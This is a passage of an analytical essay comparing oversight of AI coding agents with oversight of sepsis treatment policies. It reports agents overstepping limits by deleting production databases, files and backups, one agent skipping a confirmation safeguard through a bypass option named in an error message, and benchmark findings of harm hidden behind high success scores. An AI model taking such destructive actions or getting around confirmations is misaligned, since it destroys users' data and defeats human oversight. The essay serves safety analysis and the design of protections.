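This guidance is sensible, but the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that models did not reliably follow such advice. Cloud hosts can add protections where they receive an agent's requests. Railway's rule is that destructive actions should be slow and reversible, and that a token should give access only to what the task requires. Those protections work even when the agent has misunderstood the task.

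### Scores that miss the damage

A sepsis policy can score well on records that share its errors, as happened when time windows distorted both the training data and the evaluation. The equivalent for agents is a test that checks only whether the agent completed the task. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 150 coding tasks, each with one test for success and another for a particular kind of harm. One task required a script that merged two files and did not add the same text again if it ran twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the second file, which it had not been asked to change.

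The agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing harm. The 37% figure makes harm look more common than it is in everyday work, because the researchers kept only tasks on which weaker agents had caused harm. Still, the results show that agents with a very high success score can frequently cause harm.

A test's wording can also hide failures. When Qu and colleagues listed in the prompt what the agent was allowed to do, Claude Code never overstepped. Without the list, it overstepped in 17.1% of matched scenarios. A developer who tested only with the list would have reported no failures, although many users never write one.

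A developer can copy a software system, run an agent on the copy, inspect every file and start again, whereas a hospital cannot give the same patient two treatments. Developers therefore do not need to estimate from past records what an untried agent would do.

Testing an agent on a copy of a system is less of an advantage when the copy leaves out the dangerous part. PocketOS's agent was working on staging when it found a token that gave it access to the live system. Cross reports another case in which Claude Code was told to change only a test copy but deleted about 48,000 real files because of a Windows link between folders. Payments and equipment are even harder to copy. A test account does not show what a real recipient would do with the money, and a backup cannot undo a chemical spill. Anthropic found agents that appeared to trade cryptocurrency and to move containers of reactive chemicals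 in laboratories, though some of this activity may have been simulated.

### Familiar commands and wrong goals

Pessimism about unfamiliar actions would not have prevented the deletions above, because deleting a test volume or clearing up duplicate resources is routine work. The agent ran ordinary commands on the wrong target.

Automatic checks on commands have the same gap. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a checker that caught 95.8% of invalid commands before they ran, across 482 tools. But the request that deleted PocketOS's data was valid, so a check for invalid commands would not have caught it.

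An agent can also have the wrong goal. Prisma, which makes database tools, describes a case where a request to add one field led to the deletion of 87 tables. The settings pointed at the live database. The tool required confirmation to continue, but its error message named the option that skips the warning. If the agent's goal is to make the command finish without an error, using that option counts as progress. Similarly, the vasopressin rule earned points for lowering noradrenaline whether or not the patient lived longer.

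Unlike with a treatment policy, a user can correct an agent's goal in words. A user can tell a coding agent to leave the backup alone, without retraining it, and in tests by Qu and colleagues a written list of permissions made a large difference. But the user has to think of the danger first, and the agent has to comply. Fortune (2025) reports that during a declared freeze on all changes, an agent from the coding company Replit still had access to data on more than 1,200 executives and wiped it.

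A fixed list of hazards is less useful for AI agents than for sepsis treatment because agents can take a wider variety of actions. The AI Clinician chooses among 25 dose combinations, so Festor and colleagues could define four hazards and count them. A coding agent can destroy the same file with dozens of different commands or by writing a program to do it. Protecting the file or database itself covers all of these routes, including any that someone writing a list of forbidden commands would miss.

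### How often people refuse

Doctors in the mock intensive-care room failed to stop about one in six unsafe recommendations. For agents, the available figures mostly measure whether anyone could refuse an action. Anthropic studied nearly a million actions through its public interface and found that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

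Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption comes too late to stop a deletion that takes effect at once. These figures also don't measure how often people reject a bad command when they see it, and Grigorev saw one and let it through. An employer could measure this by inserting harmless but wrong commands into the approval queue and counting how many its staff stop, as Festor and colleagues did with doses.

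Speed makes agents harder to supervise than treatment policies. A doctor has four hours until the AI Clinician's next recommendation. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the 48,000 files were gone in 103 seconds, which works out to about 466 a second. An agent may also try to get around its supervision, which a program that recommends doses does not do.

Asking only about irreversible actions would help, because they are rare. Anthropic used Claude to classify actions and put the irreversible ones at 0.8% of the total. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, of which 16 are irreversible. The last row of the table uses the error rates of Althoubi's checker, which missed 4.2% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. A checker for irreversible actions might do better or worse.

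| When the agent asks | Requests a day | Requests about irreversible actions | Irreversible actions nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 2,000 | 16 | 0 |
| Before irreversible actions, perfectly identified | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| When a checker flags the action | 214 | 15 | About 1 |

With the imperfect checker, 93% of the requests are false alarms, and people who see that many tend to start approving them automatically. A delay puts less burden on the reviewer. If every deletion stays reversible for 48 hours, someone who notices a mistake the next morning can still undo it. Doctors can't take back a litre of fluid in the same way once a patient has received it.

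### Widening autonomy in stages

Utah's prescribing pilots relax supervision after a set number of cases. Users of AI agents tend to relax it as they gain confidence, which is weaker evidence of safety than a case count. After 750 sessions without a serious loss, a user can rule out only loss rates above 0.4%, or one session in 250, with 95% confidence.

Inside Anthropic, Claude Code gained autonomy as its measured results improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, task success is the wrong measure for deciding whether an agent may delete things, as the gap between 95% and 37% shows. An employer could let an agent read files first, then make changes that can be undone, and allow permanent changes only after counting its destructive errors.

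Developers can gather this evidence much faster than hospitals can. If an agent completes 30,000 varied tasks on copies of a system with no destructive error, its true error rate on such tasks is probably below 1 in 10,000. Nolla would need decades to show as much if it enrolled 1,000 patients a year. But the developers' result applies only to the setup they tested. In the experiments by Qu and colleagues, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. A new model, an access token with broader permissions or a switch to automatic approval would require new tests, and companies make such changes far more often than a hospital changes a drug protocol.

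Outside medicine, there is often no regulator or ethics committee to require those tests, and public records of failures depend heavily on press reports. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) both list the PocketOS case. The OECD page's AI-generated summary still reports "significant data loss", although Railway recovered all the data. Like the FDA's device reports, these lists cannot be used to estimate a rate of harm.

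Near misses may leave no public trace. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had switched off approvals because the requests slowed them down. Two of their agents deleted tables on live systems. Both tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so the company lost nothing and did not treat the deletions as security incidents. Its controls would not have stopped the same command from deleting a table that mattered.
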